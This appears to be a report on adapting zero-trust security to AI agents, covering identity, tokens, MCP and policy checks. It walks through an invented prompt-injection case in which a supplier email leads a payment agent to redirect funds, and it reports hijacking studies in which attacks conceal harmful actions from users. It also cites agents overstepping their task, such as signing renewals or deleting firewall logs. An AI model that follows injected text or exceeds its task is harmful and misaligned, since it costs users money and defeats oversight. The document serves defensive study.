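# Zero Trust for AI Agents: Identity, Least Privilege and Monitoring of Tool Calls

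## Zero trust, and how an AI agent uses tools

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which an organisation checks every request for access, rather than trusting a person, device or program merely because of where it sits on a network. Organisations first applied it to employees and their laptops, and are now adapting it to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by operating other systems, for example by searching a mailbox or paying an invoice.

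### From the perimeter to zero trust

Older corporate networks followed the perimeter model. A firewall filtered traffic between the internal network and the internet, and anyone who had logged in on the inside could reach a broad range of files and services. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why this stopped working. An attacker who got inside once, perhaps with a single stolen password, could move from machine to machine with little resistance. This "lateral movement" became one of the biggest security problems of US federal agencies. The perimeter also became hard to define, because staff worked from home or on their own phones and companies put data into cloud services that ran on other firms' computers. Much of what needed protection was no longer behind the firewall.

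The ideas behind zero trust are older than the term. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, including least privilege, the rule that a user or program holds only the access rights its job needs. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, began to publicise "de-perimeterisation", its term for relying less on network location as a reason for trust. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" and set out the model in a 2010 report called *No More Chewy Centers*. The title refers to an old joke that company networks were like sweets, hard on the outside and soft in the middle.

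Google's BeyondCorp is the best-known early example. After Operation Aurora, an intrusion widely attributed to the Chinese government, Google rebuilt its internal network along these lines, so that access to an internal application depended on the user and the device rather than on being in a Google office. By about 2015, according to the essay *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, every security vendor claimed to sell zero trust. NIST's SP 800-207, published in 2020, defined the idea in vendor-neutral terms, and the US government later made parts of zero trust compulsory. Civilian agencies had to meet a first set of objectives by 2024, and the Defense Department wants 91 specific activities in place by 2027.

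Sources disagree about this ancestry. In a 2026 white paper on zero trust for agents, the AI company Anthropic dated the idea to Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* treats Marsh as a minor figure at most, and for network security, the line from Saltzer and Schroeder through the Jericho Forum seems the better account.

### The tenets of SP 800-207

Two terms need separating before the tenets make sense. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorisation settles whether that party may have what it asks for. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender assumes an attacker has already entered. They then list seven tenets, which in plain words come to this:

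1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect. An employee's own phone may count too, if it can reach company systems.
2. All communication needs protection, wherever it starts. A request from inside the office must meet the same requirements as one from a café.
3. The organisation grants access to one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that will complete the task. Access to one resource does not bring access to another.
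4. The rules take account of present circumstances: who is asking, with what software and device, at what time, and whether the behaviour is unusual for that account.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and software, and takes none of them to be safe by nature.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the organisation repeats them as the work goes on.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

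Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal that few organisations will fully reach. The tenets are also loose about how often access must be checked. The definition of zero trust refers to decisions per request, but the third tenet refers to access per session, and the requester may have been checked only "sometime recently". Rose and colleagues do provide for fresh checks during a session, at points the organisation chooses. The timing makes little difference for a clerk who opens a personnel file and reads two pages, but it matters more for an agent that can send several hundred requests in one session.

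### How one request gets its answer

A zero-trust system has two main parts. The policy decision point determines whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point then lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out.

Suppose an employee with a company laptop wants to open the human resources database. A small program on the laptop catches the request and passes it to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine. The engine checks the employee's account and privileges, the state of the laptop, the minimum requirements for that database and any current reports of attacks. The state of the laptop includes details such as whether its operating system has the latest security fixes. The organisation sets how much weight each of these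 factors carries.

If the answer is yes, the policy administrator sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The gateway and the program on the laptop together make up the enforcement point, and the database communicates only with the gateway. The channel closes when the work is finished, or earlier if the session times out or the employee fails a renewed identity check.

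Every enforcement point has a zone behind it where the system trusts whatever has got in. Rose and colleagues compare this zone to the departure area of an airport, where everyone has passed the security checkpoint and can no longer be screened by it. Zero trust cannot eliminate the zone, but it shrinks it by moving the enforcement point as close as possible to each resource.

The paper also describes a case that the checks handle badly. An attacker who has both the credentials and the laptop of a real human resources employee may still get into the employee database, because that employee's account is allowed to use it. Other systems will remain closed to the attacker, and the policy engine may detect that the account is behaving oddly.

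### The agent loop

In this invented example, Dana is an accounts clerk who is allowed to approve payments of up to 10,000 euros. One Friday, Dana asks an AI agent to pay the week's supplier invoices.

The agent has two parts, a language model and a harness. The model takes in text and can affect things only through the text it produces. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool is an operation on another system that the harness makes available to the model, such as "search the mailbox" or "submit a payment". A tool call is the model's request to run one such operation with given arguments, such as a supplier, an amount and an account number.

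Dana's request then goes round a loop:

1. Dana types the instruction. The harness puts it into the context, which is the text the model will read, next to the company's standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model processes the context and produces an output. In this case the output is a tool call, to fetch the unpaid invoices that arrived this week.
3. The harness receives the proposed call. So far nothing has happened in any other system. The harness can run the call, refuse it, or ask Dana first.
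4. If the harness runs the call, the invoicing system does the work and sends back a result, here a list of invoices.
5. The harness adds the list to the context and runs the model again. The model now proposes another call, perhaps to search the mailbox for messages from the first supplier.

This goes on until the model produces an answer for Dana instead of another tool call. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), presents much the same process and notes that the agent may go back for tools and data many times during one task.

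The harness is an obvious place to start applying zero trust to this arrangement. Every action the model proposes must pass through it in step 3, so an enforcement point can go there. A second enforcement point can go in front of the payment system, where it will also catch requests that did not come through the harness.

### Tokens, scopes and tool servers

The payment system still has to identify on whose authority a request is made. Dana could give the agent a password, which has quickly become a common pattern, according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. But then the payment system's records wouldn't show whether Dana or the agent made a payment.

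OAuth is the usual alternative, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to use a service on their behalf without giving it a password. Dana logs in to an authorisation server, which the company or the service provider runs, and approves the access the agent requests. The server then issues an access token, a short piece of data that shows a service what the token's bearer is authorised to do. The operations a token permits are its scope. A token for Dana's agent might allow it to read invoices and submit payments but not access payroll.

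Many access tokens are bearer tokens. Any person or program that gets hold of one can use it, and the service cannot detect that it has changed hands. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, it should not pass on its own token. OAuth has a procedure called token exchange for obtaining a new one.

Without a common format for finding and calling tools, developers would have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard that provides one. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. The harness connects to the server, gets a list of its tools with their descriptions, adds the list to the model's context, and sends tool calls back in the format MCP specifies. For authorisation, the MCP specification follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. MCP depends on the server being honest, because a malicious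 server can put anything into the descriptions that the model reads. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South (2025) saw a demand for clearer authentication and authorisation practices in protocols like MCP.

### Prompt injection

One of the messages in Dana's mailbox is from an attacker posing as a supplier. It says that the supplier's bank account has changed, gives a new account number, and asks for the records to be updated before the next payment.

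The agent comes across this email while matching invoices to suppliers. The harness adds the email to the context alongside Dana's instruction, and the model processes the two together. The harness can label the email as outside material, but no ordinary software rule guarantees that the model will give the label proper weight. That depends on how its developers trained it.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. If the model responds to the email with one tool call that changes the supplier's account number and another that pays the invoice, the attacker has given Dana's agent an order without logging in to anything. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the text arrives inside a document or message. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the agent supplies the text.

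A human clerk might fall for the same email. Fraud with false bank details is older than language models, and many companies require someone to phone the supplier before changing an account number. An agent will follow such a rule only if its developers have built it in or the model happens to apply it.

The controls described so far do little here, because the agent's token is genuine, its scope includes payments, and the invoice is for less than 10,000 euros. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Rose and colleagues described a version of the problem in 2020, in software agents that help to manage a company's security. They warned that an attacker who could interact with such an agent might trick it into performing a task on the attacker's behalf. They also listed as an open issue how such agents should authenticate themselves.

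### The NIST concept paper

NIST returned to that issue in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds sample systems out of commercial products and publishes guides to them. The paper proposes to do the same for agents by showing in a laboratory how existing identity standards apply to them and publishing the result as a practice guide.

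The proposal is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only agents that an organisation runs for its own purposes, where it controls both the agent and the systems the agent reaches. Agents from untrusted outside sources are left for a later project. The planned work includes telling agents apart from people, granting and enforcing agents' rights, linking each agent to the user who delegated the work, and logging what agents do. It would also track where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that a decision about an action can take the data's origin into account. For Dana's company, that would mean knowing that the new account number came from an email.

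The standards on their list do rather different jobs:

| Standard | Its use for agents |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Lets agents discover and use tools, data sources and services |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1, with extensions | Governs how tokens that carry authorisation are made, protected and delivered |
| OpenID Connect | Adds authentication to OAuth by means of identity tokens |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs a cryptographic identity (SPIFFE is the framework, SPIRE a piece of software that implements it) |
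| SCIM | Automates the creation, updating and withdrawal of identities across systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Expresses detailed access rules as a graph of users, objects and attributes, and can change them in response to events |

The paper would add NIST's own guidelines, including SP 800-207 and a report on protecting tokens from forgery and theft. Nearly everything on the list concerns a program's identity, how it connects, or what it may access. None of the six standards can establish by itself whether a payment call came from Dana's instruction or the attacker's email.

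Booth and colleagues seem well aware of the gap, because much of their paper consists of questions. They ask how zero-trust principles apply to authorising agents, and how to set least privilege for an agent when its developers cannot fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need. Dana's agent, for example, has no reason to touch a supplier's bank details most weeks, but some weeks it has a legitimate one. Booth and colleagues also ask whether access rules can change while an agent is working, for instance when it gains a new tool. An agent may also combine data from several sources into an answer more sensitive than any one of them, so they ask how to judge whether the user may see it. On prompt injection, they ask which controls help prevent it and which can limit the damage once it has happened.

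The paper was open for comment until 2 April 2026 and drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a November 2026 conference session. In one response, SpruceID, a digital identity company, compared prompt injection to presentation attacks on biometric systems, such as holding a photograph up to a face scanner. It also proposed that an agent needing more permissions should have to request them from a human or another authorised agent, in a form that someone who has not followed the task can understand.

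The demonstration project has moved slowly since. NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI". The page announces a summary of the comments and an online hub for further material, but in November 2026 it still listed the draft project description as a future step. Meanwhile, NIST finalised related guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026) and published a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October (Booth, 2026).

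The August post gives the best idea of how NIST reads the comments. In it, NIST criticises five practices: sharing passwords with agents, issuing long-lived keys, granting access too broadly, running agents under a user's local account, and asking for human approval so often that people click "allow" without reading. These problems all predate agents, and NIST argues that the remedies will grow out of existing identity standards. Several readers who commented under the post doubted that this goes far enough. "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission," one of them wrote. The post acknowledges part of this problem, warning that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may gain more access than anyone gave it by exploiting a vulnerability or picking up credentials left unsecured.

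## Why a valid credential does not make an agent's action legitimate

When Dana's agent pays the attacker, nobody has stolen a password or forged a token. The main argument for adapting zero trust to agents starts from cases like this. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Access control allows or refuses a request on the basis of who is asking, what they are asking for, and the circumstances, such as the time of day and the state of the device.
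2. Text from third parties also shapes an agent's requests, because the model reads emails, documents and web pages as it works.
3. Such text can change what the agent requests without changing the identity under which the agent requests it.
4. A request can therefore pass every identity check and still serve an attacker.

One successful injection is enough to establish the conclusion, which is only that this can happen. How much a company should worry depends on how often premise 3 holds, which researchers have measured. Premise 1 could also change, since a policy engine could include the origin of the agent's data among the circumstances it considers. Defences that label data by source are based on this idea.

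Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call a program in this position a "hijacked authorized agent". They study agents on shared supercomputers and contrast the hijacked agent with two that are easier to stop. Authentication blocks a rogue agent, which has no valid identity, and authorisation constrains an adversarial agent, which has an identity but tries to exceed its rights. A hijacked agent already holds the full privileges of a legitimate user and doesn't need more. On a supercomputer those privileges can be wide, because shared file systems usually organise access by user rather than by project. An agent working on one dataset can then open every other dataset its user may read.

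### One payment, check by check

Suppose the supplier has sent a real invoice for 8,400 euros, and the agent follows the attacker's email, changing the bank account on the supplier's record before it pays. The company's systems check the payment like this:

| Check | What the systems find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the user genuine? | Dana logged in that morning with a password and a security key | Pass |
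| Is the agent genuine? | It is the company's own agent, running on its usual server | Pass |
| Is the access token valid? | The authorisation server issued it an hour ago, for this agent and this user | Pass |
| Does the scope cover the operation? | The token permits the agent to submit payments | Pass |
| Is the amount within Dana's limit? | 8,400 euros is less than 10,000 | Pass |
| Is the invoice real? | It matches an order, and the company has not yet paid it | Pass |
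| Is the behaviour normal for this account? | The agent pays this supplier on most Fridays | Pass |

The change to the supplier's record also passes if the token's scope covers such changes, and it may well cover them, since suppliers do sometimes switch banks.

This attack would fail if the payment system enforced a rule that someone must phone the supplier about a new account number. But the company would have that rule only if somebody had already thought about fraud with bank details. The identity checks play no part in it, and the rule would not stop an email that got the agent to pay a genuine supplier twice.

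Li and colleagues expect a hijacked agent to breach some limit on its behaviour, for instance by opening files outside its project or contacting an unapproved address. Some hijacked agents will, but the payment to the attacker stays within every limit in the table because the agent is doing the kind of task Dana asked for, with one wrong account number.

### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from a short 1988 article of that title by Norm Hardy. It describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

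Users of the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which that user had no right to modify. The operating system found that the compiler had the right to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sets of rights, its own and its user's, with no way to specify which set applied to a particular file. As a remedy, Hardy proposed capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. To send output to the billing file, a user would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, and would not have had one.

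Dana's agent is a harder case than the compiler. The compiler received the file name in a fixed place, so its designers could at least determine who had supplied it. Nothing in the model's tool call shows whether the account number came from Dana's instruction or the attacker's email. The attacker also doesn't need an account on the company's systems, whereas Hardy's user had one. Capabilities could still help, but only if the right to pay a supplier were tied to a particular bank account.

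In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and other cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance that describes the same pattern in agents. In one scenario from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, an organisation has an agent manage purchase approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit records look normal because every action appears under a trusted identity.

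The agencies blame excessive privileges, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls. That seems right for the procurement agent, where narrower access would have limited the damage. Narrower access would help less in the case of Dana, whose agent needs the right to pay suppliers to do its job.

Another scenario in the guidance is closer to Hardy's compiler. An agent that installs software updates has broad rights to change files. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks the request against the insider's rights.

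### Stolen credentials, hijacked agents and plain mistakes

A payment that the company never wanted can come about in at least three ways, and the remedies differ.

In the first, an attacker steals the agent's token and uses it from another machine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that this is easiest when organisations leave keys unchanged for long periods or share them among several agents. Zero trust defends well against this. The company can issue tokens that expire within minutes or tie them to one machine, and revoke a token once it learns of the theft.

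When an agent is hijacked, the legitimate program still uses its own token on its usual machine. Tying the token to the server doesn't block the request, because the request comes from that server. A short lifetime helps only if the token expires before the agent reads the email. Revoking the token stops further payments, but someone has to notice the problem first.

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, has an example close to Dana's. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be approved and the price within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which the company never asked the agent to do. OpenAI says an employee would recognise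 a new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional software would stop because the renewal fell outside its rules, but an agent may infer that the renewal helps with its task.

Labelling data by source would not catch this mistake, because no hostile text is involved. Nor would it catch an example from the Five Eyes guidance, in which an agent responsible for keeping a system running switches off security updates because they require restarts. To prevent errors like these, a company has to define which actions belong to the task and enforce that definition somewhere the agent can't override it. Such a limit would also stop some hijackings, but not the one in Dana's mailbox, since paying this supplier's invoice is part of the task.

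### How often injected text works

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published early measurements of agent hijacking in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built at ETH Zurich, in which an agent encounters hostile instructions while doing an ordinary task.

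The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this particular model, developing them on one group of tasks and testing them on a separate group. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for, including a bank.

CAISI also found that the average success rate of attacks rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. The attacks had five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success, the rate over 25 attempts would have been close to 100%, so some of the attacks must have failed nearly every time.

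*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of newer evidence. It analyses a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Each participant could write text into one place that an outsider might plausibly control, such as an email, a product review or a code comment. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

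Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts, and at least once against every model. They succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of 19,600. Agents that worked through tool calls, as Dana's does, were hijacked in an average of 4.8% of attempts, more often than agents that wrote code or operated a screen.

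The harmful actions were generally close to what the user had asked for. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent, and an injected message gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An access check would probably not have blocked this.

These rates may overstate the danger. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, knew the exact tool call they had to produce, and could keep trying. A real attacker would seldom have any of these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The organisers had also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, and reasoning seems to have helped a model resist attacks in the one case where a comparison was possible. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition on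 the model Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it.

In other ways, the headline rates understate the risk. They exclude attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but revealed it in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those the answer also passed the test for concealment. Even when the answer reveals a wrong payment, Dana learns of it only after the money has gone.

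The averages also include many failed experiments, and an attacker needs only one text that works. When the researchers replayed successful attacks against the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. So an attacker with access to a similar agent might test hundreds of attempts on it, then send Dana a single email with a good chance of success. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, in which the attacker tells the model it is inside a simulation with a special control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

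Buying a more capable model does not reliably improve resistance to attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance, and with 13 models that link could have been chance. The developer seemed to matter more, presumably because of differences in training. Resistance can improve between generations, though. The replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

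All 13 models in the competition date from 2025, and the rates for current models may be quite different. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on Reflection's model. The report also mentions a newer contest in which people attack complete commercial agents, including the harness. That contest's results should be more useful to a company like Dana's, which buys an agent rather than a bare model.

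Premise 3 of the argument about credentials held for every model in the competition, though much more often for some than for others. A company that relies on the model alone to recognise hostile text accepts a failure rate it probably doesn't know.

### Whether zero trust already covers agents

Hardly anybody disputes that a hijacked agent can pass identity checks. The disagreement is about what follows for zero trust.

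Rick Howard, who wrote *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* and a book on the first principles of cybersecurity, thinks zero trust needs no rewriting. If it follows from first principles, a new technology is only a new case to apply it to. Howard cites Sean Connelly, one of SP 800-207's four authors, for the view that the basic tactics still apply to agents: verify every identity, confirm that each action is legitimate, and never assume trust. Howard accepts one new idea, "least agency", which the security organisation OWASP has promoted. It extends least privilege to how much an agent may decide and do without a human, and Howard regards it as a logical next step within zero trust.

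In announcing its guide *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), Anthropic calls zero trust "a proven foundation" but says its principles "need new shape" for agents. It warns that ordinary access controls won't prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. Anthropic calls for permissions limited to a single task, cryptographic identities, protection for the memory that agents keep between sessions, and defences that operate as fast as automated attackers.

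Howard is scathing about the guide itself, which has no named authors or references, and calls it a commercial. It gets the history wrong and gives all US federal agencies a single 2027 zero trust deadline that never existed. Its long implementation section restates established practices without credit and adds tips about Anthropic's Claude Code that list features without explaining how to use them. Howard still judges the security content competent, including the catalogue of threats and the controls arranged by level. Connelly, by contrast, recommended the guide because it supports least agency.

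OpenAI's August 2026 guide takes much the same position as Anthropic's. It tells security teams that identity management and zero trust remain essential and that the frameworks are being extended for agents. OpenAI argues that a credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there. Material the agent retrieves should never be enough on its own to authorise a consequential action.

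OpenAI also suggests identifying the worst thing an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make a decision, which it calls the maximum completed effect. For Dana's agent, this is worse than the 10,000-euro limit implies. The limit applies to each payment, so the agent could send 180,000 euros in twenty payments of 9,000.

Howard and the two AI companies disagree less than the tone of the essay suggests. If zero trust includes confirming that each action is legitimate, then it covers Dana's case by definition. But nothing that the policy engine in SP 800-207 considers would show that an account number came from a stranger's email. Somebody still has to add that information or use another control instead. Whether the result is called zero trust or an adaptation of it makes little practical difference.

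The Five Eyes agencies agree with Howard about the framework but are more cautious than any of the others about using agents. They describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to manage them within existing security programmes, with a central policy decision point checking each request. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process before handing it to an agent.

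If Dana's company followed this advice, it could hardly let an agent pay invoices unsupervised. The agent might instead match invoices to orders and prepare the payments, leaving Dana to submit them. The company would save less time than it hoped, and the arrangement would protect its money only if Dana checked the account numbers. Given the measured rates, this still seems a reasonable place to start.

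### Impossible or merely tedious

Anthropic's guide includes a test for any control, which is whether it makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Howard considers this test the most useful thing in the guide.

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (April 2026) explains why the company prefers controls that hold however patient the attacker is, such as credentials bound to hardware, tokens that expire, and networks with no route to sensitive systems. Many other security measures work by making an attack tedious. They force an intruder to pass through extra machines, slow down repeated requests, or send login codes by text message. A human attacker may get bored or run out of time, but an attacker with AI agents can automate the tedious steps.

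Howard isn't sure this is entirely true. AI agents cost money to run and attackers have budgets, so a control that makes an attack expensive may still deter it. But Howard has little confidence in this objection for now, and concedes that Anthropic's view is "probably true enough".

The question helps in Dana's case because the answer depends on the attack. Binding a credential to hardware makes a stolen token nearly impossible to use elsewhere, but it doesn't slow down a hijacking. Training a model to resist injection makes hijacking tedious. At the rate measured for Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average for one success, and 200 emails cost almost nothing, so Howard's point about budgets isn't very reassuring. A better reason to think friction helps is that a stranger writing to Dana's company doesn't see how the agent responds, and a mailbox full of failed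 attempts may attract attention.

This attack fails, whatever the model reads, if the payment system pays only accounts that a person has confirmed by calling a number already on file, not the one in the email. A control that fails Anthropic's test can still be worth having. A weekly cap on the agent's total payments wouldn't prevent a fraudulent payment, but it would limit the loss.

### What respondents told NIST

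In January 2026, CAISI asked the public whether existing practice suffices, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). This was separate from the NCCoE's consultation on agent identity. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents bring novel security threats, which are holding back their adoption, and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting.

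In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 of the submissions. The most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one. Egan and Withers likewise wrote in *Agent Security RFI*, the Center for a New American Security's submission, that many of the underlying security questions "are not new".

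Respondents generally ranked prompt injection as the top threat, and they were less satisfied with existing practice for dealing with it. Several, including the security company CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argued that a company needs at least one layer of enforcement that follows fixed rules and sits outside the model. Two policy groups cited attacks that got past defences against injection and similar tricks more than 90% of the time once the attackers had adapted to those defences.

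In its submission, Docusign, which sells document-signing software, described a case much like OpenAI's, in which an agent commits its company to a $1 million renewal without a checkpoint. Anthropic and Microsoft both pointed out in their submissions that the US government's definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

Many of the respondents sell the controls they recommend, which makes their agreement less impressive. Wallsten and Oh Lam see the risk mainly in agent identity, where several companies are promoting their own designs as the foundation. Whichever design NIST chooses would become the default. They doubt the NIST standard would stay voluntary for long, because courts may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may require it.

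## Agent identity: what is identified and how it is proved

An identity system attaches a name to something, and with agents it is not obvious what that something should be. Suppose the payment system's log shows that "invoice-agent" paid a supplier at ten past two on Friday. An auditor could take the name to mean any of these:

| Candidate | In Dana's case | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that processes the emails | When someone updates or replaces it |
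| Configuration | The system prompt (the company's standing instructions) and the set of tools | When someone edits the prompt or adds a tool |
| Running process | The copy of the harness at work on a company server that afternoon | At every restart |
| Session | The period for which Dana is connected to the agent | When Dana logs out |
| Task | Paying this week's invoices | When the work is done |
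| Owner | The accounts department, which answers for the agent | When the company reorganises |

An agent's model and instructions can change within days while its name and account stay the same, which raises the question of what is being identified. The question hardly arises for a human clerk, who is still the same person with a new laptop or job description.

### Facets and principals

OpenAI treats an agent's identity as a combination of facets rather than choosing one. These include a bill of materials, which lists the software behind the agent and gives evidence of where it came from, and a runtime identity for the process doing the work. The task also has its own identifier, as the client program and the session often do. OpenAI wants every deployed agent to have a named owner and warns companies not to treat an agent's identity as interchangeable with an employee's.

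Under a simpler rule from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, developers should build each agent as a distinct principal (a party that can be assigned access rights) with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a registry of its agents, refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it, and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. The rule would stop agents from sharing passwords and keys, but it doesn't define what counts as one agent.

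Proposals differ on what they identify as the agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines the lasting part of an agent as its identity record, its memory, and its versioned code, prompts and tools. The model, harness and server can all be replaced. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) instead treats an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program that needs its own identity, and gives each agent exactly one identifier. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, and an IETF working group has since adopted it.

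### Hard cases

If the provider replaces the model behind Dana's agent overnight, the identity checks still give the same results in the morning, because the harness, prompt, tools and certificate have not changed. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether behaviour would also stay the same. They gave three models identical instructions and memories, then put each under pressure to break workplace rules, for example from an impatient manager. The models chose a compliant option in 93.8%, 94.5% and 97.1% of runs. For two of the three pairs of models, the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

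These differences are small, and one only just passed the statistical test. The models also came from three different developers, so the result is weak evidence of how far an ordinary version update would shift behaviour. But the instructions raised compliance by 5.8 percentage points on one model and made no clear difference on the other two. Asking the agent would not have revealed this difference, because all three models said they were strongly committed to the rules in every run. If Dana's company approved its agent after testing it, the approval applies to the agent with the old model.

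Now suppose the company runs two copies of the agent from one configuration, one for Dana and one for a colleague. If both use the same credential, the payment system can't distinguish one copy's payments from the other's. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an early and exploratory IETF draft, explains that the person who creates an agent usually isn't authorised to set up credentials at each outside service, so all the agents of an installation share one. The draft proposes that the platform hosting the agents sign a statement for each of them, containing an identifier that stays the same if the agent is renamed and is never reassigned to another agent. Once an outside service has been set up to trust the platform's signature, it can accept new agents without registering each one.

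Dana's agent might also start a sub-agent to read the mailbox. Under the Five Eyes rule, the sub-agent is a new principal and needs its own keys. If it uses its parent's token instead, everything it does will appear in the log as the parent's action. If both agents run in the same process, a system that identifies processes can't tell them apart. Which rights the sub-agent should inherit is a matter of delegation.

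In the last case, somebody edits the system prompt and deletes the sentence telling the agent to question any change of bank details. The edit may change how the agent handles the attacker's email, yet the certificate stays valid. A company can detect the edit by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if even one character does. Correcting a typo changes the hash just as deleting a safeguard does, so a person still has to judge which has happened.

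None of the six candidates works in all four cases. For access control, the running process is the most practical unit because it can hold a key and prove that it does. The company then also has to record the agent's other attributes, including the model and prompt versions, the task and the owner.

### How a process gets an identity

The proofs use pairs of keys. A program signs data with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A certificate is a document in which a trusted authority ties a name to a public key.

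Giving a certificate to a new process raises an awkward problem. The process needs some way to prove what it is, but if the proof is a password stored in its files, anyone who can read the files can copy it. SPIFFE, the identity framework on NIST's list, relies on evidence from the machine instead. For Dana's agent, its software SPIRE would work like this:

1. An administrator registers the name "invoice-agent" and the properties a process must have to receive it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, gives examples such as the user account the process runs under, details of the cloud machine, and a hash of the container image (the package that holds the program and its files).
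2. A SPIRE helper program on each server proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is running on.
3. The harness starts up and asks the helper for an identity, without presenting any password.
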